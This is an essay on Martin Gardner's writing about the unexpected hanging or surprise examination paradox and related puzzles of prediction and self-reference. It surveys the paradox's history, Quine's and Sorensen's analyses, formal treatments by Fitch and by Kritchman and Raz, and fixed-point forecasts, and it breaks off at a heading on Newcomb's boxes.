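# Martin Gardner on the unexpected hanging, prediction paradoxes and self-reference

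## What did Gardner say about the unexpected hanging?

Martin Gardner (1914–2010) was an American writer on mathematics, magic and pseudoscience. From January 1957 into the 1980s he wrote "Mathematical Games", a column in *Scientific American* that brought puzzles and a good deal of real mathematics to the general public. His degree was in philosophy, and some of his columns deal with puzzles that philosophers had been debating in their journals. Among these are prediction paradoxes, in which a prediction seems to defeat itself or become unusable because the person it concerns reasons about it. Gardner later devoted a column to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled two boxes according to its forecast of what you will choose.

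The best-known prediction paradox is the unexpected hanging, which philosophers more often tell as a surprise examination. Someone learns that an event will happen within a fixed period, on a day they cannot know beforehand. They construct an apparently sound proof that the event cannot happen, and then it happens. Gardner wrote about the paradox in his *Mathematical Games* column in Scientific American in March 1963. *The Unexpected Hanging and Other Mathematical Diversions* (Gardner, 1969) reprints the column as chapter 1, with an addendum drawn from readers' letters. The 1991 edition has a longer bibliography and an afterword in which Gardner remarks that philosophers still disagree. The other nineteen chapters are mostly on other mathematics (knots, the number *e*, peg solitaire, queens on a chessboard), so the hanging was a topic for one monthly column rather than a research programme.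 *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (Chow, 1998) says mathematicians know the puzzle in its hanging form because of Quine and Gardner.

### The puzzle before 1963

Nobody is certain who thought of the paradox. After the column appeared, Lennart Ekbom, a mathematics teacher in Stockholm, wrote to Gardner that Swedish radio had announced a civil-defence exercise for the following week in 1943 or 1944. The announcement added that no one would be able to predict, even on the morning of the exercise, when it would take place. Ekbom noticed that this was logically odd and discussed it with students at Stockholm University. One of them visited Princeton in 1947 and heard the logician Kurt Gödel mention a variant.

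Chow thinks the Swedish drill is probably the earliest version. The evidence is one man's memory after about twenty years, and he could not say which year it was, but his account fits the Harvard logician W. V. Quine's memory that the puzzle spread by word of mouth in the early 1940s. The style of reasoning is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* mentions German folktales of 1756 in which it is already recognizable.

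Donald John O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, was the first to publish the puzzle, in the journal *Mind* in July 1948. In his version, a military commander announces a "Class A blackout" for the following week, which he defines as a blackout that the participants cannot know about until after six in the evening that day. O'Connor concluded that the exercise could not take place. He compared the announcement to "I am not speaking now", a sentence that contains no contradiction but that nobody can speak truly. L. Jonathan Cohen agreed in 1950 and called the announcement a pragmatic paradox, meaning a statement made false by the act of saying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this label does not fit very well, because the commander reveals that there will be a blackout but not which evening it will be, and he promised to keep only the evening secret.

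Michael Scriven pointed out in *Mind* in July 1951 what these writers had missed, which is that the commander can simply go ahead. The participants have convinced themselves that no blackout is possible, so a blackout on any evening will surprise them, just as he said it would. Kim and Vasudevan, in *How to Expect a Surprising Exam*, find it curious that nobody seems to have acknowledged this in print before Scriven. Scriven relished what he called the "flavour of logic refuted by the world". Without his observation, the puzzle is only about a clumsy announcement, and O'Connor would have been right to think it rather frivolous. Scriven's version is much nastier because the proof that the event cannot happen helps to bring it about.

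By 1963 several versions of the paradox had been published. Wischik (1996), in *The paradox of the surprise examination*, credits Quine with the condemned man, Shaw with the examination, and Lyon with a hand of cards, including an ace, that someone turns over one by one. Gardner's material was therefore mostly second-hand, and he said so. He contributed a careful selection of versions, each leaving less to argue about than the one before.

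### The judge's decree

Gardner's telling, of which Cambridge University Press' *Into the Intro* (2014) gives the opening pages, starts on a Saturday. A judge who always keeps his word tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on some day of the coming week, Sunday to Saturday, and that he will not know which day until someone informs him that same morning. Back in the cell the prisoner's lawyer breaks into a grin, because he thinks that nobody can carry out this sentence. His argument is the backward elimination:

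1. Suppose they leave it until Saturday, the last day. On Friday afternoon the prisoner is still alive, one day remains, and he knows which day it is before anybody tells him. The decree rules this out, so Saturday is impossible.
2. Suppose they choose Friday. On Thursday afternoon only Friday and Saturday remain. Saturday is impossible, by step 1, so he knows that it will be Friday. That breaks the decree again.
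3. In general, number the days 1 to 7 and suppose that the argument has already struck out every day after day *k*. On the afternoon before day *k* the prisoner is alive and has one candidate left. He knows the day, so day *k* goes too. Repeat until *k* = 1.

By this time the prisoner understands the argument and finishes it himself. Only tomorrow remains, he reasons, and they cannot hang him tomorrow because he knows about it today. On Thursday morning the hangman arrives. The prisoner did not expect him, so the judge has kept his word in every detail.

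Step 2 relies on more than step 1 does. The prisoner rules out Saturday because only one day would be left on Friday afternoon. To rule out Friday, he has to imagine Thursday afternoon, with two days left, and be sure that the judge will not choose Saturday. His only reason to be sure is his confidence that the decree will come true. The lawyer's glib argument hides this difference, and the prisoner says each day can be ruled out "in exactly the same way", but Gardner's further versions of the paradox make the difference clear.

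### An egg and thirteen spades

People who hear the hanging story tend to avoid the puzzle by pointing out that the judge might change his mind or the prisoner might die on Tuesday. To rule out such objections, Gardner first borrows a version from Scriven. A friend hides an egg in one of ten numbered boxes while your back is turned, and asks you to open them in order. He guarantees that you will find an unexpected egg, meaning that you cannot deduce which box it is in before you open that box. You reason that the egg cannot be in box 10, because you would expect it there after finding the first nine boxes empty. With box 10 ruled out, the same reasoning rules out box 9, and so on down to box 1. You conclude that all ten are empty, start opening them, and find an egg in box 5.

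This version removes the week. The egg is already in its box when you begin to reason, so no later decision or accident can affect the case, and the question of whether statements about the future are true yet does not arise. You still depend on your friend's word that there is an egg and that it will be unexpected.

The thirteen spades remove half of that dependence. Your friend shows you the spades from ace to king, shuffles them, and puts one face down on the table. You name them in order, starting with the ace, and he answers "no" until you reach the right one. He bets a thousand dollars to your dime that you will not be able to deduce the card before he says "yes". Because you have seen the cards, you don't have to take anyone's word that the one on the table is a spade. The wager replaces a promise, so you only have to believe that your friend wants to keep his thousand dollars, even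 if you doubt his honesty.

The same elimination applies here. He can't have chosen the king, because you would know it was the king once you had named the other twelve cards. With the king ruled out, the same reasoning rules out the queen, and so on down to the ace. Yet when you look at the back of the card, you have no idea what it is.

Choosing the card at random doesn't help the friend much. He has a one in thirteen chance of putting down the king and losing the bet. If he takes the king out before dealing, you can work out that he has done so, and then the queen would lose him the bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same strategy for a teacher who draws the day of a surprise test by lot.

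### The ace and the deuce

Gardner then reduces the pack to two cards, the ace and the deuce of spades, a case he considers central to the paradox. You will name the ace first.

Suppose the card is the deuce. You say "ace", your friend says "no", and you earn the thousand dollars by deducing that it must be the deuce. You know that the card is the ace or the deuce because you saw both cards, and that it is not the ace because your friend has just told you. Gardner regards this as about as strong a deduction as anyone can make about a matter of fact.

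Suppose instead that the card is the ace. To win, you must deduce this before your friend has answered anything. This seems easy. He would lose by putting down the deuce, and he does not want to lose, so he has put down the ace. You say so, and he says "yes". Have you won?

Gardner says you cannot deduce that the card is the ace. This time the deduction needs two premises, that the card is one of two and that your friend's prediction will hold (or, equivalently in the betting version, that he chose the card to make it hold). But if the deduction is good, the ace loses him the money as surely as the deuce would, so he has no reason to prefer the ace and you have no reason to name it. You then cannot deduce the ace, which makes it a safe card for him after all, and that seems to be a reason to think he chose it. You can repeat this reasoning indefinitely without reaching a proof.

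He adds that you would still be wise to bet on the ace, since it probably is the ace. But the wager was about what you can deduce, so a good guess would not win it. This standard is stricter than the ordinary idea of surprise, and it matters how much of the paradox depends on it. Kim and Vasudevan use the ordinary idea. They count an event as surprising if, just before it happened, you thought the probability that it would not happen was at least α, where α is some threshold above one half. In the two-card case, the deuce can never surprise you, because you are certain of it by the time you reach it. The ace surprises you only if you gave it a probability of 1 − α or less. The probability you can assign to being surprised is therefore at most 1 − α, which is under one half, so you cannot coherently think your friend's prediction is more likely true than false.

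With more cards things get easier for him. Each card before the last can carry a chance of up to 1 − α when you come to it, so with *n* cards the chance of a surprise somewhere along the line can reach

$$1 - \alpha^{\,n-1}.$$

For α = 2/3 that is one third with two cards, about 91 per cent with seven days, and over 99 per cent with thirteen spades. It never reaches 1, and Kim and Vasudevan prove in general that nobody can accept such an announcement with complete certainty. This partly explains why students in a long term readily believe in surprise tests and are still surprised by them. Gardner's circle applies fully only to someone who insists on certainty, as the prisoner and his lawyer do.

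### Where the prisoner goes wrong

Gardner concludes that the judge speaks truly and that the prisoner's reasoning is wrong from its first step. Even on Friday afternoon, the prisoner cannot validly conclude that a Saturday hanging is impossible.

Gardner argues for this using the tenth box, after you have opened the other nine and found them empty. If you assume only that one of the ten boxes holds an egg, you can deduce that it is in the tenth. The egg is then expected, so your friend was wrong. If you also assume that your friend was right to call the egg unexpected, your two premises conflict, and you can't conclude anything about the box. An egg in box 10 would therefore be unexpected. Your friend was right on both counts, but you learn this only when you open the box.

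Gardner credits the main idea to a short paper that Quine published in *Mind* in 1953. Quine has the prisoner set out four possibilities for the next day: he hangs and knows it now, he does not hang and knows it now, he does not hang and does not know it now, or he hangs and does not know it now. The prisoner can rule out the two in which he knows. Of the two that remain, the last would fulfil the decree exactly, so he has no grounds for accusing the judge of contradicting himself. Caws (1967), reviewing a collection of Quine's essays, explains that, for all the prisoner can tell, the judge was bluffing, and a man who is unsure whether he will hang at all is certainly unsure about the day. On this view, the elimination argument refutes the supposition that the prisoner *knows* the decree will come true, but not the decree itself.

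Gardner also drew on the Scottish mathematician Thomas O'Beirne, whose article "Can the Unexpected Never Happen?" had appeared in *The New Scientist* in May 1961. O'Beirne argued that one person can know a prediction to be sound while another cannot know this until the event. Suppose someone hands you a closed box and tells you that there is an egg in it. He knows he is right because he put it there, but you find out only when you open the box. The judge, the friend with the egg and the friend with the spades are all in the same position as the person who filled the box. The hearer is not entitled to use the prediction as a premise in an argument that the prediction is false. Gardner blames this manoeuvre on a roundabout kind of self-reference.

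The obvious objection to Quine's answer, which Gardner adopts, is that it makes the prisoner too ignorant. According to Kim and Vasudevan, Saul Kripke objected in 2011 that a student who hears a teacher announce a surprise exam does, under normal conditions, know that one is coming. Likewise, if the man who hands you O'Beirne's box is as trustworthy as Gardner stipulates, you would ordinarily say that you knew about the egg before you looked. One can avoid the objection by denying that anybody ever knows anything about the future, but it would be absurd to accept that just to solve one puzzle. Kim and Vasudevan ask for an account on which the student accepts the announcement and is still surprised, and Gardner does not have one.

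Gardner's own treatment is also loose, because his verdict that the first step fails fits the hanging better than the cards. You saw the spades, so you know that the card on the table is one of them whatever your friend says, and a friend who puts down the king loses his money. There the first step is sound and the trouble begins with the queen, just as in the small game the deduction of the deuce is sound and the deduction of the ace is not. In the hanging, both halves of the decree rest on the judge's word, so if the prisoner comes to doubt that he will be surprised, he has reason to doubt that he will be hanged. Gardner remarks that everybody takes the hanging itself for granted. If the prisoner were as sure of it as you are of the spades, he could rule out Saturday after all. The lawyer's argument would still fail, because the elimination would break down at Friday instead. Where it breaks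 down depends on how the hearer knows that the event is coming, and Gardner leaves this out of his summary.

### The gold bracelet

Gardner's shortest version of the paradox leaves out the elimination argument. Taking a hint from Scriven, he imagines a husband who is truthful and keeps his promises. The husband tells his wife that tomorrow, for her birthday, he will give her a completely unexpected present, and that it will be the gold bracelet she saw in Tiffany's window.

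This version has only one day and one named gift, so a long chain of inferences or a slip of memory during the week cannot explain the paradox. If she believes she will get the bracelet, it won't surprise her, and he will have said something false. But if he can say something false, he might break either half of the promise. He might give her the bracelet without the surprise, or surprise her with a vacuum cleaner instead. Gardner argues that she has no rational way to choose between these possibilities, and therefore no rational ground for expecting the bracelet.

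Gardner needs the wife to expect the bracelet only if she can deduce that she will get it, as he needed the card player to rely on deduction. A wife who reasoned less strictly would expect it quite confidently, because a man who names the shop has probably been there. If she accepts only a deduction, the husband can do just what he said. On the morning of her birthday she opens the box and finds the bracelet, which she had no logical reason to expect.

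## Is self-reference what goes wrong in the prisoner's argument?

Gardner compared the roundabout self-reference in the prisoner's argument to a card that the English mathematician Philip Jourdain devised in 1913. The front reads "The sentence on the other side of this card is true", and the back reads "The sentence on the other side of this card is false". If the front is true, the back is true, so the front is false. If the front is false, the back is false, so the front is true. You therefore cannot consistently call either sentence true or false, even though each refers to itself only through the other.

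The judge's decree is less like Jourdain's card than it seems. By Gardner's own account the decree is true, and the prisoner finds this out on Thursday, whereas no event could make the sentences on the card true. The prisoner's opinion of the decree does go in circles, because each reason to believe it becomes a reason to doubt it. This leaves open whether the decree refers to itself at all, and whether the prisoner's elimination of days fails for that reason.

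### Counting words and finding eggs

Plenty of self-reference is harmless. Catch question 34 in Gardner's book concerns a sentence that counts its own words, which anyone can check by counting. "This sentence has five words" is true. Its apparent negation, "This sentence does not have five words", is also true, because it has seven. The two don't contradict each other, because "this sentence" refers to a different sentence in each.

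Gardner also printed a letter from two readers at Stanford, George Varian and David Birkes, who used self-reference to "prove" that the egg in Scriven's ten boxes is always in box 5. Slightly simplified, they draw a rectangle around two statements:

1. Every statement in this rectangle is false.
2. The egg will always be in box 5.

Statement 1 cannot be true, because it would then be one of the false statements. So it is false, which means at least one statement in the rectangle is true. That has to be statement 2, and the egg is in box 5.

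You can tell that something is wrong by writing "box 6" in statement 2, since the same argument then puts the egg there. The flaw is the assumption that statement 1 must be either true or false. Suppose the egg is in box 8. Statement 2 is then false, and statement 1 is true exactly if it is false, like the liar's sentence "this statement is false". Statement 1 therefore has a truth value only if the egg is in box 5, and by taking for granted that it has one, the readers assumed what they set out to prove. Logicians know a shorter relative of this trick as Curry's paradox: "If this sentence is true, the egg is in box 5." (If you put "provable" in place of "true", a similar construction leads to Löb's theorem instead of a contradiction.)

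Whether self-reference causes trouble depends on what a sentence attributes to itself. A sentence can safely describe its own length, but not assert its own falsehood. The prisoner's argument concerns what he can deduce, and it takes some work to see whether self-reference of that kind is safe.

### The announcement as a formula

Chow works with the examination version. A surprise exam must at least be one whose date the students cannot deduce beforehand, but he asks what they are supposed to deduce it from. If they may assume nothing, the elimination never starts. If they may assume only that there will be an exam that week, they can rule out the last day but no other. To rule out the day before, they need to know that the last day is impossible, and that depends on the promise of surprise, which they are not allowed to assume. The elimination reaches Monday only if the teacher means that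 nobody can deduce the date *from this very announcement*.

So the students do need self-reference. R. Shaw pointed this out in 1958 and thought it settled the matter, since a definition that refers to itself is normally illegitimate in mathematics. But Kurt Gödel had already found a legitimate way to do it. He gave every formula a number, expressed "formula number *n* is provable" in arithmetic, and built formulas that contain a description of their own number. In 1964 the logician Frederic Fitch applied this technique to the surprise exam. In Chow's presentation the week has two days, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ mean that the exam falls on day 1 or on day 2. The announcement becomes a sentence $S$ equivalent to

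$$\big(Q_1 \text{ and } [S \Rightarrow Q_1] \text{ is unprovable}\big)\ \text{ or else }\ \big(Q_2 \text{ and } [(S \wedge \neg Q_1) \Rightarrow Q_2] \text{ is unprovable}\big).$$

Fitch can now repeat the students' argument as a proof:

1. Suppose $S$ is true and there is no exam on day 1. The left half is then false, so the right half holds and the exam is on day 2. This proves $(S \wedge \neg Q_1) \Rightarrow Q_2$.
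2. The right half requires that no such proof exist, so the right half is false. If $S$ is true, the left half must hold, and this proves $S \Rightarrow Q_1$.
3. The left half requires that no proof of *that* exist. Both halves are false, and so is $S$.

Unlike the sentences on Jourdain's card, $S$ has a perfectly stable truth value. It is just false, for purely logical reasons.

This doesn't explain how the teacher succeeds, since a contradiction cannot come true and she appears to have kept her word on Wednesday. Critics also pointed out that there would be no puzzle if she had planned a surprise exam in secret, so the problem must somehow involve telling the students. Chow answers both objections. Fitch refuted the statement that the students need to complete their argument, but the teacher need not have meant that statement. She could have meant something weaker that does come true on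 Wednesday, for instance that the students will in fact be startled. Telling the students matters because it changes the content of her words to something like "there will be a surprise exam even though I am now telling you so", which is why $S$ has to mention itself.

The same goes for the judge, who need not have meant anything as strong as $S$. Chow's reply is less help with Gardner's thirteen spades, where the wager is explicitly about what you can deduce and being startled doesn't count. It also leaves open what the prisoner may reasonably believe after hearing the decree, which most philosophers have treated as the real question.

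### An exam tomorrow

If the week has only one day, the announcement becomes "there will be an exam tomorrow but you do not know ...". The problem remains, even though the word "that" refers to the exam and the sentence is therefore not about itself.

Let $p$ stand for "there will be an exam tomorrow" and $Kp$ for "you know that $p$". Suppose you knew the whole announcement, $p \wedge \neg Kp$. You would then know both $p$ and $\neg Kp$. Since you know $p$, $Kp$ is true. But nobody can know a falsehood, so $\neg Kp$ is also true. This is a contradiction, so you cannot know the announcement. It may well be true, though, and the teacher can know it.

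The American philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a statement like this a blindspot: it can be true, but a particular person at a particular time cannot know it. In *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox* (1982), he explains that he arrived at the idea through G. E. Moore's puzzle about why it is absurd to assert "It is raining but I do not believe it". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alonzo Church gave the proof above in a referee's report in 1945, and Fitch published it in 1963. Logicians are still working out how far it extends. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) starts from Moore's sentences and relates a statement's unknowability to what happens when someone announces it, including cases where the announcement eventually makes it false.

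Blindspots also help with Gardner's tenth box. He thought you could deduce nothing about it because your friend's two assurances conflict, but in classical logic contradictory premises imply everything, so you could deduce that the egg is in box 10, that it isn't, and that it is in box 3. Gardner should have concluded that such a deduction gives you no *knowledge*. He was also wrong that the assurances contradict each other. "The egg is in box 10 and you do not know it" is consistent, and a contradiction appears only if you add that you know the statement is true. Without that addition, an egg in the last box can be unexpected, as Gardner wanted. *The Solution to the Surprise Exam Paradox* (Levy 2009) defends the same result for the last day of an exam week, partly by appeal to blindspots.

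Sorensen's 1988 book *Blindspots* argues that the students, unlike Quine's prisoner, can know on Sunday that the announcement is true. For a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the announcement amounts to "either the test is on Monday and you do not know it beforehand, or it is on Wednesday and you do not know it beforehand, or it is on Friday and you do not know it beforehand". Each alternative is a blindspot, but the whole "either... or" statement is not. Similarly, you can sensibly believe that the number of stars is either even without your believing it or odd without your believing it. If Monday and Wednesday pass without a test, only the Friday alternative remains, and on Thursday the students can no longer know it. They have lost knowledge even though they have forgotten nothing and the teacher has done nothing to lose their trust, and a Friday test would surprise them.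 The teacher's colleagues can work out that the test must be on Friday, but asking them would not help the students.

This is a good answer to Kripke's complaint that a student who hears such an announcement does normally know that an exam is coming. It also locates the students' error, which was to rule out Friday by assuming that on Thursday they would still know what they had known on Sunday.

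Robert Binkley had argued in 1968 that a student who foresees that he won't believe the announcement on Thursday should not believe it on Sunday either. The Stanford Encyclopedia fairly objects that the student needn't defer to a future self who may never exist. He would disbelieve the announcement on Thursday only if no test had come by then, and on Sunday he has no reason to expect that.

### Stars instead of days

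Chow writes out the two-day case in the logic of knowledge, using no formula that refers to itself, and finds four assumptions that cannot all hold. The assumptions are that the students know whatever follows from what they know, that they know all logical truths, that they know nothing false, and that on the eve of day 1 they know they will still know the announcement on the eve of day 2. Anyone who knows the announcement on the eve of day 2 can rule out an exam on day 2. So on the eve of day 1 the students already know that the exam must be on day 1, which makes the announcement false.

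The most obvious assumption to question is that the prisoner will still know the announcement later, since people forget things. In 1952, Paul Weiss had instead held that a prediction about a free choice is not yet true when someone makes it, so nobody can know it yet.

Sorensen invented a version in which neither way out is available. A teacher lines up Art, Bob, Carl, Don and Eric so that each can see the backs of the students who come before him in the alphabet. She shows them four silver stars and one gold one, secretly puts a star on each back, and announces that the student with the gold star must take the exam and will not know that he has it until they break formation. The students argue that Eric cannot have the gold star, because he would see four silver stars and know. They then rule out Don, and so on down to Art.

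In this version everything has already happened, so nobody has to remember anything overnight. The premise "On Sunday the students know that they will know" becomes "Art knows that Eric knows". Art can't be sure that Eric knows the announcement is true, though hearing it together makes this seem undeniable. If Eric sees four silver stars, the announcement amounts to "you have the gold star and do not know it", which is a blindspot for him, and Art can't rule this out because he sees nobody's back. Sorensen's diagnosis therefore carries over to the new version, with a place in the line instead of a day of the week.

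### Knowing and proving

In 1960, David Kaplan and Richard Montague instead made the self-reference stronger. They read the announcement as ending with an extra alternative, "or this announcement is known to be false". Then they reduced the number of possible exam days to zero, which left only "This sentence is known to be false". If that sentence is true, it is known to be false, so it is false. This proves that it is false, and we know what we have proved, so the sentence is known to be false, which makes it true.

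This is the paradox of the knower, and there is a serious theorem behind it. Suppose that a formal language can express "sentence number *n* is known", and impose three conditions:

- whatever is known is true;
- the principle that whatever is known is true is itself known;
- whatever can be proved from something known is also known.

Kaplan and Montague constructed a sentence $S$ equivalent to "it is known that not-$S$". If $S$ is true, then not-$S$ is known, and by the principle that whatever is known is true, not-$S$ is true. The principle therefore implies not-$S$. Since the principle is itself known, and what follows from it is known as well, not-$S$ is known. But then $S$ is also true, which is a contradiction. No concept of knowledge can satisfy all three conditions in a language that contains such a sentence.

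The theorem's relevance to the prisoner is less clear. The judge never said "or this decree is known to be false", and without that clause nothing remains of his decree once the days are removed. Chow described the knower in his 1998 survey, but later decided that it was a separate paradox and removed papers solely about it from his bibliography.

Kritchman and Raz (2010) connect the exam more closely to Gödel's theorems in *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem*. They begin with a five-day version of Fitch's sentence. The sentence is contradictory, so on Tuesday night the students can use it to prove that the exam is on Wednesday. They can also use it to prove that the exam is on Thursday, so it would be silly to say that they know the day. Kritchman and Raz therefore count the students as knowing the day only if they can prove that the exam is on that day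 and cannot prove that it is on any other.

With this change, the students can no longer eliminate every day. Suppose it is Thursday night and there has been no exam. The students can prove that the exam is on Friday. To show that this would break the teacher's word, they must show that they cannot also prove that it is on another day, which requires showing that their mathematics together with the announcement is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The students can only conclude "if all this is consistent, the exam is not on Friday". To rule out Thursday as well, they would need to prove this without the "if". Students who believe in the consistency can rule out Friday, but the exam can take place on any other day.

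Kritchman and Raz also turn the exam argument into a new proof of Gödel's theorem. The complexity of a number is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin showed that for some large $L$, a consistent theory cannot prove of any particular number that its complexity exceeds $L$. Let $m$ be how many of the numbers from 0 to $2^{L+1}$ have complexity greater than $L$. There are fewer programs of length at most $L$ than numbers in this range, so $m$ is at least 1. If $m$ were exactly 1, you could prove which number was complex by exhibiting short programs for all the others, which Chaitin's result rules out. So if the theory is consistent, $m$ is at least 2. If the theory could prove its own consistency, it could prove that $m$ is at least 2, then by the same reasoning at least 3, and eventually that $m$ is larger than the number of numbers in the range. Here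 $m$ corresponds to the exam day, and the step-by-step elimination is sound once you grant the assumption it is meant to refute, that the theory can prove its own consistency.

### Other meanings of surprise

The most recent full analysis, Dietzfelbinger's *Dismantling the Surprise Test "Paradox"* (2026), rejects the idea that self-reference is to blame. It uses ordinary propositional logic and gives the teacher six options, a test on one of five days or no test. The students reach a contradiction and then treat one of the steps leading to it ("there cannot be a test") as an established fact. They also confuse the claim that the teacher has chosen a suitable day with the claim that she could not have chosen otherwise. Dietzfelbinger argues that the announcement tells them only that a surprising test is possible, and he proves that on this reading a truthful teacher, self-reference and unlimited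 powers of proof can coexist. But on this reading the students learn almost nothing except that the teacher would like to surprise them. This is the old difficulty with Quine's answer, and Sorensen deals with it better.

Dietzfelbinger reports that there is still no consensus after some eighty years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some principles that people have given up to escape the paradox, including that every statement is true or false and that we know what we competently deduce from what we know. Chow attributes the stalemate to the story's vagueness about "surprise". He says the story can be made precise in several reasonable ways, with different flaws, and the disputants mostly argue about which version is the real one.

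Chow also reports an unpublished calculation by Karl Narveson that gives "surprise" a quite different meaning. A teacher holds one quiz every week and wants it to be as surprising as possible on average. Narveson measures the surprise by $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability of a quiz that day given that there has been none so far that week. The best $q$ for a day with $n$ days still to come after it follows from

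$$q_n = e^{\,s_{n-1}-1}, \qquad s_n = s_{n-1} - q_n, \qquad s_0 = 0,$$

where $-s_n$ is the average surprise that the teacher can still achieve. For five days the results are:

| Day | Probability of the quiz | Probability if there has been none yet | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.1620 | 0.162 | 1.82 |
| Tuesday | 0.1654 | 0.197 | 1.62 |
| Wednesday | 0.1713 | 0.255 | 1.37 |
| Thursday | 0.1844 | 0.368 | 1.00 |
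| Friday | 0.3169 | 1 | 0 |

The average surprise is about 0.98, slightly higher than the 0.96 from giving each day an equal chance. The teacher can publish the table without spoiling anything, and there is no paradox. But in nearly a third of all weeks she gives the quiz on Friday, when everybody expects it. The chance of a Friday quiz raises the average by keeping the students uncertain earlier in the week, but a judge who had promised the prisoner a surprise could not use her table, because a Friday hanging would not surprise him.

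## Can a choice be predicted when the chooser knows about the prediction?

Narveson's teacher can publish her table of quiz probabilities because it stays accurate after the students read it. Many forecasts become inaccurate once they are published. If you tell a man he will take a bath this evening, he can prove you wrong by not taking one, even if he would have done so had you said nothing. Gardner liked puzzles in which every forecast the predictor can make is wrong, and he connected them with the problem of free will.

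### Two lights and two cards

A computer forecasts whether an event will happen in the next three minutes by turning on a red light for "yes" or a green light for "no". If someone asks whether the green light will go on, either forecast is wrong. Turning on green forecasts that green will stay off, while turning on red forecasts that green will go on, and it doesn't. Gardner didn't know who had thought of this first. He also had a version that needs no equipment, in which you ask a friend "Will the next word you speak be 'no'?" and insist on a "yes" or "no".

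He made a bet out of the puzzle in his column for May 1961, in which, according to Scientific American's *Martin Gardner* page, he "meets the legendary Bertrand Apollinax". The column became chapter 11 of *New Mathematical Diversions*, now in the catalogue of the AMS, the American Mathematical Society. Gardner described a variant in *The Whys of a Philosophical Scrivener* (1983), a book about his own beliefs. Its chapter on free will, which Jan Novotný translated into Czech as *Mystérium svobodné vůle* (2000), has these rules:

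1. Two cards lie on a table. One has "yes" on it and the other "no".
2. Gardner describes an event that either will or will not happen in the room within five minutes.
3. You forecast whether it will happen by picking up a card. He bets a million dollars against your loose change that you will be wrong.
4. The event is "You will make your forecast by picking up the 'no' card".

Whichever card you pick up, your prediction is wrong, because the event happens if you pick up "no" and doesn't happen if you pick up "yes". If you leave both cards on the table, you haven't made a prediction. Gardner retells the story in *aha! Gotcha* as "The Swami's Prediction", in which a girl hides the sentence under her father's crystal ball until he has written down his answer.

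The swami and the computer fail because their answer decides whether the event happens, in a way that makes the answer wrong. Neither has to be contrary, since the swami doesn't know what the sentence is and the computer has no wish to be unpredictable. A bystander who sees you reaching for the "yes" card can correctly write down that you will not pick up "no". As with Sorensen's blindspots, the difficulty depends on the predictor's position rather than on the event.

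Let $p$ be the forecast and $f(p)$ what happens once the forecaster has announced it. The forecast is correct if

$$p = f(p),$$

and mathematicians call such a $p$ a fixed point of $f$. With only "yes" and "no" available, there are four possible functions $f$. Someone who ignores forecasts does the same thing whatever you announce, so one of your two answers is right. Someone who always does as you forecast makes both answers right, and you needn't know anything about him. Only a contrarian, for whom $f(\text{yes}) = \text{no}$ and $f(\text{no}) = \text{yes}$, leaves you without a correct answer. Gardner's lights and cards are wired up as contrarians.

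### Forecasts that survive publication

Pollsters have a milder form of this problem. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll, but some of her supporters stay at home when she seems sure to win. Let the share she gets after a published forecast $p$ be

$$f(p) = 0.6 - 0.4\,(p - 0.5).$$

If the pollster publishes 60 per cent, the candidate gets 56, and he looks incompetent even though his private estimate was perfect. He should publish about 57.1 per cent. If $f$ gives her share of the vote for each published forecast, then $f(0.571) \approx 0.571$, so this forecast is correct even though publishing it changes the vote.

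Herbert Simon showed in a 1954 paper on election predictions that if the voters' response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result, then some forecast will still be correct after it is published. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published the same idea that year for economic forecasts, such as prices. The proof is short when the forecast $p$ and the result $f(p)$ it produces are single numbers from 0 to 1. The difference $f(p) - p$ cannot be negative at $p = 0$ or positive at $p = 1$. If $f$ is continuous, the difference must be zero for some $p$ in that range, and publishing that $p$ gives a correct forecast.

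An announced probability can be correct even for a contrarian, provided his response varies continuously with the announcement. Suppose that when you announce a probability $p$ that he will say "yes", he says it with probability $f(p) = 1 - p$. If you announce 0.3, the probability becomes 0.7, but if you announce ½, it is ½, so ½ is a fixed point and your announcement is correct. It is a weak prediction, though, because you have told him only that he might do either.

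This escape doesn't always work. A stricter contrarian might say "yes" whenever you announce ½ or less, and "no" otherwise. His response jumps at ½, so the theorem doesn't apply, and no announcement is correct. The forecaster also has to know $f$, that is, how people would react to every forecast he might publish, which an ordinary poll doesn't measure. Gardner's bet accepts only "yes" or "no", so you can't avoid losing by announcing a probability instead.

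### Keeping the forecast secret

The simpler remedy is to keep the prediction secret from the chooser. Gardner imagined a superior being who knows that you will take off your shoes before you go to bed next Thursday. If the being tells you, you can make the prediction wrong by going to bed in your shoes. If it doesn't, your choice cannot depend on what it predicted, and the prediction can be right.

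Michael Scriven, who had supplied Gardner with the egg in the ten boxes, argued in 1965 that keeping a prediction secret isn't enough. Suppose a predictor has all the facts about you, the relevant laws of nature and enough computing power to work out what you will do. Nothing seems to prevent you from having the same things. You can then repeat the predictor's calculation and do the opposite of what it predicted. So a person who wants to avoid prediction can do so even if every event has a cause.

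David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had not shown that you and the predictor can both finish calculating. To work out what you will do, the predictor has to work out the result of your calculation about the predictor, and you have to repeat the predictor's calculation, including the part about you. The time each of you needs therefore depends on how much time the other has.

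Suppose, for instance, that reproducing someone's calculation always takes more steps than the original did. If you perform $c$ steps and the predictor performs $d$, the predictor can reproduce your calculation only if $d > c$, and you can reproduce the predictor's only if $c > d$, so you can't both succeed. There may still be a predictor with enough time for any given chooser, and a chooser with enough time for any given predictor, but no pair in which both have enough. Scriven needs such a pair, and he assumed that one exists without arguing for it.

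I think the reply is decisive against Scriven's argument, but it doesn't show that people are predictable.

 It leaves room for a predictor with a faster computer than yours, or one that has merely noticed what people like you usually do.

### Newcomb's boxes

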